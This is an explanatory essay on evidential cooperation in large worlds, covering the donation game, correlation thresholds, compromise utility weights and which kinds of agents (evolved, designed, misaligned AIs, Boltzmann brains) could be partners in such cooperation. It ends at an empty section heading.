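# Which kinds of agents must be included in evidential cooperation across a large universe

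## What is evidential cooperation in a large universe?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea from decision theory about how to treat the values of agents so far away that we can never interact with them. If the universe contains many agents who make decisions much as we do, then our promoting their values is evidence that they promote ours. Each agent does this by making its own region more like what the others would want. Oesterheld (2017) gave the first long treatment of the idea, which he called multiverse-wide superrationality, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, published the paper.

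Anyone who accepts the argument still has to decide whose values to help. Evolved species and the agents they design, such as AIs, are the obvious candidates. Whether they are the only ones is an open question, and few people have written about it.

### The donation game

The argument starts from a game that Oesterheld adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A game master writes to 20 people and asks each to reply with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and the game master tells them all that he picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

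| What the players send | Your payoff |
|---|---|
| All 20 send C | 19 × $2 = $38 |
| All 20 send D | $5 |
| You send D, the other 19 send C | $38 + $5 = $43 |
| You send C, the other 19 send D | $0 |

Suppose k of the other players send C. You then get 2k dollars if you send C and 2k + 5 dollars if you send D. D is $5 better whatever k is, so D is the dominant strategy. Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by its effects. Your letter cannot change the other 19 letters, so the causal answer is D. If all 20 players reason this way, they get $5 each, but they would have got $38 each if they had all sent C.

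Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. Imagine first that the other 19 are exact copies of you, with deterministic brains, reading the same letter in the same room. Then you must all send the same letter, which rules out the two rows of the table with mixed letters. C is better because it gets you $38 rather than $5.

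If the other players merely resemble you, your choice is a less certain guide to theirs, but the same calculation works with probabilities. Let p be the chance that any given player sends C if you send C, and q the chance that she sends C if you send D. You expect 38p dollars from C and 38q + 5 dollars from D, so C is better whenever p − q is more than 5/38, or about 0.13. For example, a player who thinks the chance is 60% if she sends C and 40% if she sends D expects $22.80 from C and $20.20 from D. In this literature, "correlation" means the gap between p and q, which is how much one agent's choosing an act raises the probability that another chooses the matching act.

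In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) called this kind of cooperation superrationality and compared it to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. He argued that if reasoning alone determines whether to cooperate or defect, everyone who reasons well will make the same choice, so each player only needs to ask whether she prefers that everyone cooperates or that everyone defects.

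In 1983 Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends, with payoffs of $57 each if all cooperated and $19 each if all defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which gave each defector $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Twenty bright people who knew that the others were about equally bright thus made different choices, though this does not settle what they should have chosen. Oesterheld leans towards the view that people who take superrational arguments seriously do not correlate strongly with the average person.

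Philosophers also disagree about the underlying theory. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, open box untouched. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because if you cooperate with a copy and do well, a causal theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you could have had $5 more by defecting. ECL requires rejecting, or at least doubting, the purely causal view, but it does not depend on evidential decision theory in particular, since several rival theories also favour cooperating with a copy.

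### From twenty players to a large universe

Another variation on the game shows why the idea has so little use on Earth. Suppose that on the way to post your C, you meet a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games, who tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so the argument for C fails. We are usually in a similar position with the people around us, because we know their habits and incentives and can often ask them what they will do. Our decision therefore adds little to what we already know.

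We know almost nothing about agents beyond the reach of any signal, so our own decisions could be among the better evidence we have about them. Oesterheld points out that such agents are already playing something like the donation game if three conditions hold. There must be many of them, so that some reason as we do. They must have different goals, because agents who all wanted the same thing would pursue it without any argument from correlation. And they must care about what happens far away, including here, since otherwise nothing we do in our region would count as a benefit to them. An agent must meet some further conditions before cooperating with it can be worthwhile. Without contact, neither side can make promises to the other or punish it, so our choices can support cooperation only as evidence of what the other agents choose.

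Acausal trade is a related idea that people mostly discuss for superintelligent AIs. Each party models the other in detail, for instance by reading its source code, and cooperates only if it predicts from the model that the other will cooperate too. Evidential cooperation doesn't need such a model, because each agent treats her own decision as evidence of what agents who reason like her will do.

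The premise that there are many such agents comes from cosmology. Light has had only a finite time to travel since the big bang, so we can see only part of the universe, and nothing suggests that the universe ends where our view does. Most cosmologists also think that space went through inflation, a very brief phase of exponential expansion early on. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) describes inflation as stretching small connected regions far beyond the distance we can now observe and leaving our own patch looking flat. It also explores an alternative to inflation in which the visible universe is still a small piece of something much larger.

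Flatness matters because a flat space with the simplest geometry is infinite. According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), flatness remains broadly consistent with current observations, although data from the Planck satellite have historically been the outlier. No measurement could prove that space is infinite, because a universe with curvature too slight for our instruments to detect would look the same and might be finite, though still enormous.

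In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark writes that inflation generically predicts an infinite space in which every possible starting arrangement of matter occurs somewhere. He considers this rather uncontroversial, though he grants that parallel universes in general are "as controversial as they are popular". In a 2003 article, *Parallel Universes*, he crudely estimates that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away.

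ECL could work even in a finite universe, provided it contained enough civilizations. Oesterheld uses the word "multiverse" for any universe or set of universes large enough to hold many agents, whether the room for them comes from endless space, endless cycles of expansion and collapse, or the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He also argues that even someone who gives a large universe only a 50% chance should act mostly as though it were real, because her decisions matter far more if many other agents make similar ones. The argument fails for some values. Someone who wants to raise the average welfare of everyone in existence has more influence in a small universe, and might reasonably act as though the universe were small.

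### Where the gains come from

Oesterheld gives an example of how cooperation can leave the participants better off. A woman who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering lives in a region where little of it remains. She can use her next effort to reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others with her values. Or she can help build a society of happy people who make art, do science and explore, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. Another woman, who lives elsewhere, cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her region is already full of them, but it also contains wars, blood sports and suffering wild animals, and she could relieve a lot of this suffering while giving up little of its art.

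Suppose the art lover's figures mirror the suffering reducer's. If each woman follows her own values, each gets 1 unit from her own efforts and nothing from the other's. If both help, each gives up that 1 unit and receives 100. Both gain because each has reached diminishing returns on what she wants, while what the other wants is still easy to achieve in her region. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a 2017 summary, Lukas Gloor describes this as comparative advantage, where each participant should work on whatever she is best placed to do among all the things the participants value. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her, as long as someone who reasons like her is well placed to benefit her values.

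Oesterheld also works out the general case under simple assumptions. There are n agents whose decisions correlate perfectly, and pursuing one agent's goals neither helps nor hinders another's. Each agent can produce either b units for herself or B units for each of k participants chosen at random. If she benefits herself, all the others benefit themselves too, and she ends up with b. If she helps, all n agents help, and each has a k/n chance of picking her, so she can expect n × (k/n) × B = kB. Helping is therefore better whenever kB is greater than b. Her own values get no priority, so she should help even a single stranger who would gain slightly more than she would.

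Helping is harder to justify when the correlation is weaker. If her helping raises each other agent's chance of helping by only c, her gain in a large population is roughly c × kB. The suffering reducer, who can give 100 units by losing 1, then breaks even when c is one in a hundred. But this holds only if the agents whose choices correlate with hers have different goals. If they share her goals, her decision to help is evidence that they too are neglecting what she cares about, so her losses grow along with her gains. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with others, and therefore doubts that ECL should change what humans do.

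### Whose values go into the compromise

The two women have an easy time of it, since their situations match and each can see what the other would want. With many participants, all of them in different circumstances, it is much less obvious what "helping" consists of. Oesterheld's answer is a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the participants' values that each of them would promote in her own region:

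u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Each u measures how well things go by one participant's values, and each λ is the weight those values receive. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum like this one if it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does. If each participant values the universe by adding up the value of what happens in separate regions, as a total utilitarian does, everyone can maximise the sum in their own region without knowing what the others are doing.

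Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that unless all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, some other arrangement would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. The theorem does not specify the weights, which are hard to choose. Oesterheld objects to rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adding, because a millionaire who shared equally with a beggar on those terms would give up half her resources for very little. He prefers weights that give every participant the same expected gain, while Treutlein prefers a solution from bargaining theory.

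Setting weights requires a list of participants, and the list affects what each of them should do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players who reason alike own some cakes and have different tastes. They can send one another cakes but not messages.

| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | Could end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
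| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

To reach the last column, player 1 keeps her cakes, player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, and player 3 sends her strawberry cake to player 2. If player 3 is not on the list, player 2 can send all three of her vanilla cakes to player 1, who can send back her strawberry cake, leaving them with cakes worth 8 and 4. Both players now act differently, though nobody's tastes have changed. Similarly, a suffering reducer who adds a new kind of agent to her list may find that she should build something she would otherwise not have built.

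"Including" an agent can mean counting its decisions among those that our own are evidence about, or giving its values weight in what we do. Oesterheld deliberately combines the two by taking the agents whose decisions correlate with ours as his players and summing over their values. But the two don't always go together. A distant reasoner very like us might care only about her own planet. Our decisions would be evidence about hers, but nothing we did here could serve her values, so giving them weight would have no effect. A distant species might want a galaxy full of music but reason nothing like us. Giving weight to that wish would be no evidence of help for our own values, unless other agents who do reason like us wanted the same music. Even a large weight may have little effect in practice, because if we have hardly any idea what an agent wants, its values will seldom change our decisions.

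Oesterheld argues that choosing which agents to include is itself a decision that correlates with the decisions of agents who think like us. If we look for a convenient reason to leave others out so that we can do less for strangers, we should expect those agents to find convenient reasons to leave us out.

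## What must be true of an agent before including it can pay?

An agent can reason much as we do and still be a poor partner, for example because it wants nothing that anyone else could provide. Oesterheld lists five conditions an agent must meet before a compromise with it can produce gains. The agent's decisions must also correlate with ours. These conditions apply equally to evolved species, AIs and anything else, so we can test a candidate without knowing its origin.

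### Oesterheld's five preconditions

The agent must care at least somewhat about how the world turns out, not only about its own experiences or conduct. A woman whose one moral aim is never to lie has nothing to gain from the cooperation of people on another planet, because they can't help her keep that rule. If she wanted there to be less lying in the universe as a whole, a distant civilization could help her by teaching its children to be honest.

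Oesterheld thinks that most people whose morality consists of rules also have wishes of this wider kind. For example, someone who would never kill usually also wants fewer murders in general. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, only 23.6% described themselves as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. The condition therefore excludes fewer agents than one would expect from the number of professed consequentialists.

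The agent must also care about regions where other participants live. The distant reasoner who cares only about her own planet doesn't meet this condition. Many agents will be somewhere between her and complete impartiality. Most people in rich countries, for example, would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and they tend to prefer local causes even when their money would do more good abroad. If an agent cares only a little about distant events, we have to do more for it in our region to make the same difference by its values.

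A species that has never thought about other parts of the universe is not necessarily indifferent to what happens there, since it may believe that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. It will not try to help us, because it does not know that anyone else exists, but we can still do things that it would welcome.

Next, other participants must be able to work out what the agent wants in enough detail to act on it. Suppose a species prizes one intricate pattern of coloured stones because of something in its early history. Nobody elsewhere could guess the pattern, so if every other pattern is worthless to the species, others can't help it even if they want to. They don't need a complete description of an agent's values, though. People manage to help one another even though hardly anyone could write down all of their own values. We also don't need to know today what the agent wants, as long as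 we can influence successors who will be better at working it out. It is harder to say how much anyone could infer about real aliens or AIs.

Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, think it is better to cooperate if agents know enough, on average, to make the arrangement worthwhile for one another than to cooperate only with agents who know how to benefit us. If we were that selective, others would probably exclude us in the same way.

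Even when we know what an agent wants, we may be unable to provide it. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who have art, science and philosophy and are more inclined than humans to think about problems like the donation game. But they care only about Namuhs, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs. We can do nothing for them, so how well they reason doesn't matter. If they instead cared about all conscious beings and merely believed that few species were conscious, we could help them by treating well any creatures here that met their criteria for consciousness.

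He also imagines a civilization of the best mathematicians in a finite universe, who want interesting mathematics to be known. They value a proof only the first time someone finds it. They would probably have already proved anything we could prove on their behalf.

The agent must also have some power to help others. A mind that can think but controls nothing outside itself might understand and accept the whole argument for ECL, but it could not act on it, so its agreement would benefit nobody.

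Finally, everyone must do better if they all help than if none does. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. They reason identically, and each has 100 tons of steel. If each uses half the steel for the other's product, the two universes together will contain 100 tons of paperclips and 100 tons of staples. The totals would be the same if each monarch ignored the other, so they have no reason to cooperate.

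This result depends on how much value each extra ton of steel adds. Suppose the value of the paperclips in a universe is the square root of the tons of steel used to make them. The queen gets √100 = 10 if both monarchs make only their own products, but √50 + √50, or about 14, if both split their steel evenly. If the value is instead the square of the tonnage, she gets 100² = 10,000 when they make only their own products and 50² + 50² = 5,000 when they split. Helping each other would then leave both worse off.

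Oesterheld expects cases with no possible gain to be rare, because most resources serve some goals better than others and a single act can often serve several goals at once. Although a piece of steel can't be both a paperclip and a staple, a society can be both happy and virtuous.

### Why the agent's decisions must correlate with ours

An agent could meet all five conditions and still not be worth helping, like the species that wants a galaxy full of music but reasons nothing like us. Oesterheld concludes that we can safely exclude agents who do not cooperate on superrational grounds at all. Someone who adopts this rule need not fear that others will adopt it too, because she is a cooperator herself and will still receive their help.

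Most cases are less clear-cut, because correlation comes in degrees. Take two players, each of whom can either keep a benefit worth b or give the other player a benefit worth B. As with p and q in the donation game, let P(C|C) be the chance that the other player helps if you help, and P(C|D) the chance that she helps if you don't. If you help, you can expect P(C|C) × B. If you don't, you keep b and may receive her gift anyway, so you can expect b + P(C|D) × B. You should therefore help if

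P(C|C) × B > b + P(C|D) × B

Subtracting P(C|D) × B from both sides and then dividing by the difference between the two probabilities gives

B > b / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

This assumes that the difference is positive. The table shows how quickly the required benefit rises as the difference shrinks.

| Chance she helps if you help | Chance she helps if you don't | Difference | B must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
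| 100% | 0% | 1 | b |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 5/3 × b (about 1.67b) |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 10b |

You should give to a perfect copy of yourself whenever the gift is worth more to her than what you give up is worth to you. If she is only 10 percentage points more likely to give when you do, you should give up $1 only when she would gain more than $10. If she is no more likely to give when you do, no gain to her is large enough to justify the gift. Oesterheld takes this to mean that we benefit more from helping agents who correlate with us more strongly, though he leaves open whether the result holds in more complicated arrangements.

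The formula assumes that both players face the same choice. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden (2023) considers cases where they don't. In one example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can only transfer money to Alice dollar for dollar. Each thinks that cooperating raises the chance of the other's cooperation by 50 percentage points. If the deal is for Bob to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, or about 17 cents. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which is also 17 cents.

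More generally, if one player can adjust the size of her contribution, some deal will suit both whenever

(Alice's correlation with Bob) × (Bob's correlation with Alice) × (Alice's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1

Leverage here means the benefit a player gives for each unit she gives up. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. Bob provides little benefit for each dollar he spends, but Alice has enough leverage to make up for it. An agent who is not very good at helping others can therefore still be worth including.

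However, two players are a poor model of a large universe. Finnveden next supposes that Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples and can make either product for $6. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each raises the other's chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so no deal is possible.

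Now suppose that there are vast numbers of agents like Alice and equally many like Bob, and that each agent's decision makes others of the same kind 20 percentage points more likely to decide the same way. Alice's main loss is then the paperclips that others like her give up, and the ones she gives up herself hardly matter.

Say that each paperclip lover gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each staple lover gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. The expected changes for each agent on either side are then:

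| | Gain from the other kind | Loss from one's own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip lovers | 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 paperclips | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 paperclips |
| Staple lovers | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 staples | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 staples |

Both kinds gain, even though the correlation between them is too weak for a deal between one Alice and one Bob. In a large population, the important figure is the ratio of our correlation with an agent's decisions to our correlation with the decisions of agents who share our values. DiGiovanni suspects this ratio is low.

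How common each kind of agent is can also affect the terms. In Treutlein's model, agents weight gains and losses by how likely they think another agent is to be of each kind. Suppose we believed that three quarters of agents shared our values and the rest shared a different set. If everyone joined the compromise, we would gain only if each agent of the other kind gave us more than three times what each agent of our own kind gave up. Finnveden notes that the two sides can adjust their contributions to make up for unequal numbers, but only if they agree on the numbers.

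### Why the agent need not be able to repay us

An agent's inability to return a favour is no reason to leave it out of ECL, although in everyday life we often leave people out of arrangements for that reason. Chi and Aldred show this with three agents who reason very similarly and know that they do.

| Agent | Gets by doing nothing | Can do instead | Gets if all three help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | Clap her hands, which gives B $4 | $7 |
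| B | $1 | Whir her antenna, which gives C $5 | $4 |
| C | $2 | Stamp her wheel, which gives A $7 | $5 |

Only C can help A, and A can never help C in return, just as B can never help A. If A decides against clapping because B can't help her, she should expect C to decide against stamping for the same reason. A will then get $1 instead of $7. Clapping and stamping have nothing in common as acts, but each agent can think of her choice as one between keeping money and giving it.

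Real choices are seldom so easy to match. Chi and Aldred suggest that agents could instead make a general commitment to cooperate with others who do ECL, and that this decision would be similar for everyone even if it later led them to act very differently.

Oesterheld applies the argument to cases where help can go in only one direction. In his example, a man called Luca cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that computation alone cannot produce it. Luca also believes that some universes consist only of computation, and that their inhabitants think about Newcomb's problem much as he does. Since he thinks none of them are conscious, nothing they do in their own universes can matter to him. But they may well care about what happens in his universe, and he has found ways to promote their values that require little of him. Oesterheld thinks Luca should promote them, because doing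 so makes other agents more likely to promote Luca's values, including agents he cannot help.

The same reasoning covers agents who do not know about us. The inhabitants of a universe with very simple laws might see no reason to believe in any other universe and cooperate only among themselves. Oesterheld argues that people in more complicated universes should help them anyway. There may also be agents who know about us but whose values we cannot discover, and we would still like them to help us.

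Helping Luca's beneficiaries is consistent with the rule that only correlated agents are worth helping. That rule excludes agents who would not cooperate with anyone, whereas his beneficiaries are willing to cooperate but cannot reach him. Any cooperator might be in the same position with respect to someone more powerful, so every cooperator has reason to want a rule that includes agents in that position.

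The argument is weaker when agents know their exact positions. Suppose each person in a long row can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. If nobody knows her place in the row, each person probably has someone before her who reasons as she does, so each should give. If everyone knows her place, the first person has nobody before her and gains nothing by giving. The second person can predict that the first will keep her $2, so she has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after her. Oesterheld thinks they can avoid this if they settle on a policy before learning their places. A civilization that knew it was the most powerful anywhere might have no such reason to be generous, but we know far too little about other civilizations to know that about ours.

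Finnveden gives an example in which two people, X and Y, gain more by leaving out a third, Z. X and Y each have a button that costs the presser $1 and Z $1, and gives the other of the pair $3. Z's button costs her $1 and gives X and Y $1 each. All three can also send one another money. If only X and Y press, they gain $2 each and Z loses $2. If everyone presses, the group gains $3 in total, which is too little to give X and Y $2 each without Z losing money. Finnveden thinks X and Y would probably cooperate at Z's expense, unless there were some wider reason to treat her fairly.

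Here X and Y can exclude Z without fear of being excluded themselves, because they already know which places they occupy. If all three had chosen a policy before learning their places, each could have expected an average of $1 if everyone pressed and about $0.67 if only X and Y pressed. Z is a poor candidate for the compromise because she would lose by it, even if she could repay the others.

That an agent could never repay us is therefore no reason to exclude it. For any candidate, the questions to ask are:

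1. Does it care about how the world turns out, as well as about its own experiences and conduct?
2. Does it care about what happens in regions where other participants live, including ours?
3. Can we or our successors work out roughly what it wants?
4. Can we do something towards what it wants, and can it do something for values other than its own?
5. Would the participants, including this agent, all be better off if they all helped?
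6. Is our helping evidence that it helps others, and is the correlation strong enough for the expected gains to outweigh the losses?

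## Does every agent come from evolution or design?

Nobody could ask those six questions about every agent in a large universe, so writers on ECL sort agents into broad kinds, usually by origin. An agent may have evolved, as humans did, or other agents may have made it, as people make AIs. If every agent has one of these two origins, we can hope to learn something about all of them by studying evolution and design. But a compromise that covers only these two kinds might leave out partners we ought to include if some agents have neither origin.

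Oesterheld writes in one sentence that, on conventional views of the multiverse and its physical laws, almost all of its inhabitants either evolved or descend from agents who did. He concludes that we can use our knowledge of evolution to predict what they value. In a footnote, he suggests that the most notable exceptions are probably Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form when scattered particles randomly come together in the right arrangement. He sets them aside because they have no significant impact on the universe.

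"Descend" here has to include being built by evolved agents. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to build superintelligent AI eventually, because evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve. He notes that such an AI might not share its makers' values, but it would still owe its existence to agents who evolved.

### Finnveden's three groups

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers separately how much more we should care about the values of other humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs. He is concerned with universe-wide values, meaning those for which effects outside the region we can reach would matter most if we could make them large enough. He calls an AI misaligned if its values are very different from those intended by the evolved species that first created it.

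It makes sense to consider humans separately from other evolved species because we know much more about human values. If some humans hold a universe-wide value, we know that an evolved species can come to hold it, and that minds very like ours can too. We can also serve that value easily, by supporting the people who hold it or listening to their advice. With aliens we have to rely on basic guesses, such as that they would prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones. Finnveden still expects almost all of the gains from cooperation to come from very distant agents rather than from our neighbours on Earth.

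Finnveden also has practical reasons for separating aliens from misaligned AIs. Evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours and face decisions more like ours, which strengthens the case for correlation. AI is progressing quickly and humanity may fail to align it, so we may soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm the values of misaligned AIs. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he tentatively suggests that cooperation with evolved aliens makes such interventions 1.5 to 10 times as important, and he considers misaligned AIs separately.

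Aligned AIs have no group of their own because they share their makers' values, so anyone who promotes the makers' values also promotes theirs. An agent of any other origin likewise needs no separate place in the compromise if its values are already represented.

The scheme has a small gap. A species might deliberately build an AI that wants something none of its members want, perhaps as an experiment or a work of art. Suppose the AI wants only to arrange pebbles in spirals. It has the values its makers intended, so it is not misaligned by Finnveden's definition, but promoting pebble spirals would not serve the values of any evolved alien.

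He does not claim that his groups cover everyone. He lists the implications of ECL that he considers plausibly important, and says he may not have thought of others. Chi and Aldred avoid the question by ordering possible partners by their similarity to you. They start with a near-copy of you in different-coloured shoes, followed by an identical twin, a random human, a random biological being and finally a random intelligent being of any sort, including AIs. That last group could include an agent that neither evolved nor had a maker, though they don't mention one.

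Nobody seems to have published a fuller defence of the claim that every agent comes from evolution or design, or a denial of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL lists nine pieces from 2023, none with a title about this question, and says ECL is not currently a research priority for the Center.

### The chain of designers

Oesterheld does not explain why almost all agents should have evolved or have evolved ancestors, but we can reconstruct an argument that fits his remarks:

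1. Any agent either has a maker or has none.
2. If we trace an agent back to its makers, and those makers back to theirs, we eventually reach agents that nobody made.
3. Natural selection is the only process we know of that reliably produces agents that nobody made.

It would follow that almost every agent either evolved or has an evolved agent somewhere among its makers.

Logically, every agent either has a maker or has none, but "maker" has to include people who make agents by accident. If a researcher trains a program to sort mail and it turns out to have goals of its own, she has made an agent. Makers can also be remote. Suppose a civilization dies out and leaves behind machines that copy themselves imperfectly. After a million years, their descendants might resemble animals more than machines. Nobody designed these creatures, but their history still traces back to an evolved species.

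It is less obvious that every chain of makers has a first maker. In our own region it must, because the big bang was only about 14 billion years ago and was far too hot for agents to survive. But in a universe with no beginning, a line of machines might always have existed, each built by the one before. None of them would descend from anything that evolved. Such a line would need an endless supply of energy and materials, so it may be physically impossible, but the idea is not contradictory.

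These machines are still designed agents, so they fit the looser claim that every agent comes from evolution or design. But if there are enough of them, they are a counterexample to Oesterheld's claim that almost all agents have evolved ancestors. A universe that allowed travel into the past might provide another counterexample, in which an agent goes back and builds its own maker.

The argument depends most on the claim that only natural selection reliably produces agents that nobody made. Selection works when things copy themselves with small variations and some variations leave more copies than others. Useful changes then accumulate over many generations, so something as complicated as a brain doesn't have to appear all at once. Storms, crystals and stars form without selection, but they don't seem to have goals.

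However, an agent might arise without evolution or design. Perhaps a network of chemical reactions could fill an ocean, gradually settle into patterns that kept it going, and eventually begin to pursue goals, all without reproducing or competing with rivals. We know of nothing like this, but we have only seen agents arise on one planet, so we can't rule it out.

Selection also needs a steady supply of usable energy, like the sunlight that reaches Earth. Once the stars have burned out, chance may be the only way for a new agent to form.

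### Borderline cases

Some agents come from both evolution and design. One example is a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a scanned brain closely enough to behave as the original person would. Engineers make the program, but its values are those that evolution and culture gave the person they scanned. We can therefore treat it as an evolved agent for the purposes of a compromise.

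Emulations might change over time. Oesterheld points out that they could copy themselves and think faster than humans, and might become more numerous and powerful than us. He also predicts that they would be more willing to adopt non-causal decision theories. If employers mostly copied the emulations who enjoyed office work, then after many rounds of copying the typical emulation might want things that few humans have ever wanted.

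Finnveden judges whether an AI is aligned by comparing its values with what the original species intended, even if another AI built it. Suppose a species builds an AI to protect its forests, and that AI builds a faster successor that, because of an error, cares only about counting trees. The successor is misaligned by this definition, even if the first AI was perfectly aligned. The definition applies only if there was an original species, so machines in a line with no beginning would be neither aligned nor misaligned.

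Simulated beings can come from either evolution or design. A programmer might create a simulated woman and give her whatever values he likes, which would make her a designed agent. Or he might create a simple artificial world and let creatures reproduce and compete in it for millions of simulated years. Selection would then produce the creatures' values, even though the programmer made their world. We would learn more about these creatures from what helped them survive than from what the programmer wanted.

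Developers of modern AIs don't usually write out the goals they want an AI to have. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that it scores better on some measure. Like natural selection, this favours whatever works, but people choose the measure and the process doesn't need a population that reproduces. Chi and Aldred suggest that we could learn about distant agents by asking which values evolution or gradient descent selects for. An AI trained by gradient descent is a designed agent, though its makers' intentions may be a poor guide to what it wants. If many such AIs later copied themselves and competed for computers and electricity, natural selection could shape their values too.

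All of these cases fit the claim that agents come from evolution or design, but knowing that an agent had a maker is not enough to infer its values. A faithful emulation, a creature that evolved in a simulation and a misaligned AI all had makers, but their values come from quite different sources.

### What Boltzmann brains are

A better candidate for an exception is an agent that forms by chance. The idea goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work concerned entropy. The entropy of a physical state is higher when more arrangements of its particles look the same from outside:

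S = k log W

Here S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Entropy nearly always rises because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. Milk disperses through coffee, for example, and does not separate out again. Eventually a closed system reaches thermal equilibrium, where its entropy is at its maximum. But its particles still move at random, and occasionally they form a more ordered arrangement. If we measure entropy in units where k is 1, the chance of a decrease in entropy of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large decreases are far rarer than small ones.

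In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be infinitely old and mostly in equilibrium, and that we might live in the aftermath of a fluctuation the size of our galaxy. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that observers don't need a whole galaxy, and that smaller fluctuations are much more common. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later took this reasoning further, as Carroll (2017) recounts in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. They concluded that most observers in such a universe would be the smallest fluctuations that could think, perhaps a lone brain in empty space with false memories of a life on Earth.

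Carroll argues that evolution is much more likely than chance to produce a brain only in surroundings like Earth's, which are far from equilibrium because the early universe had extremely low entropy. In a universe at equilibrium, evolution could begin only after a fluctuation large enough to produce a living world, which is enormously less likely than a fluctuation that produces one brain. Natural selection is therefore the most reliable source of agents in the aftermath of a big bang, but not in every place and time.

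Boltzmann brains became a problem for modern cosmology in 1998, when astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space contains a small, constant amount of energy. If that energy never changes, matter will keep thinning out and space will cool toward a fixed temperature just above absolute zero. It might stay there forever, rather like Boltzmann's eternal universe.

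Carroll makes a rough estimate of how often brains would form. He assumes that a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which weigh about a gram. The fall in entropy is the brain's mass divided by the temperature of space, when both are in the same units of energy, and comes to about 10^66. The rate is then about e^(−10^66), a number so small that it makes no practical difference whether we count brains per second or per billion years. He compares two imaginary universes, both about as large as the part of ours that we can see:

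| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | About 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe | About e^(10^122) seconds |
| Ordinary observers | Between 10^11 and 10^124 | Between 10^11 and 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | Practically none | About e^(10^122) |

The lower figure for ordinary observers is roughly the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. The upper figure allows for huge numbers of simulated minds, but the brains in the long-lived universe outnumber even those.

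Physicists disagree about whether our universe will produce Boltzmann brains, which would form through random fluctuations. Sean Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack have argued that empty space will settle into a quantum state that does not change with time, so no brains will form in it. Their argument depends on disputed questions about quantum mechanics and gravity. If space has only a finite number of possible states, for instance, it can never settle completely and fluctuations will continue. Empty space might also decay into a different form before a brain can appear. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) considers versions of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions, and finds that each such model clearly determines whether Boltzmann brains occur.

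### Why such theories undermine themselves

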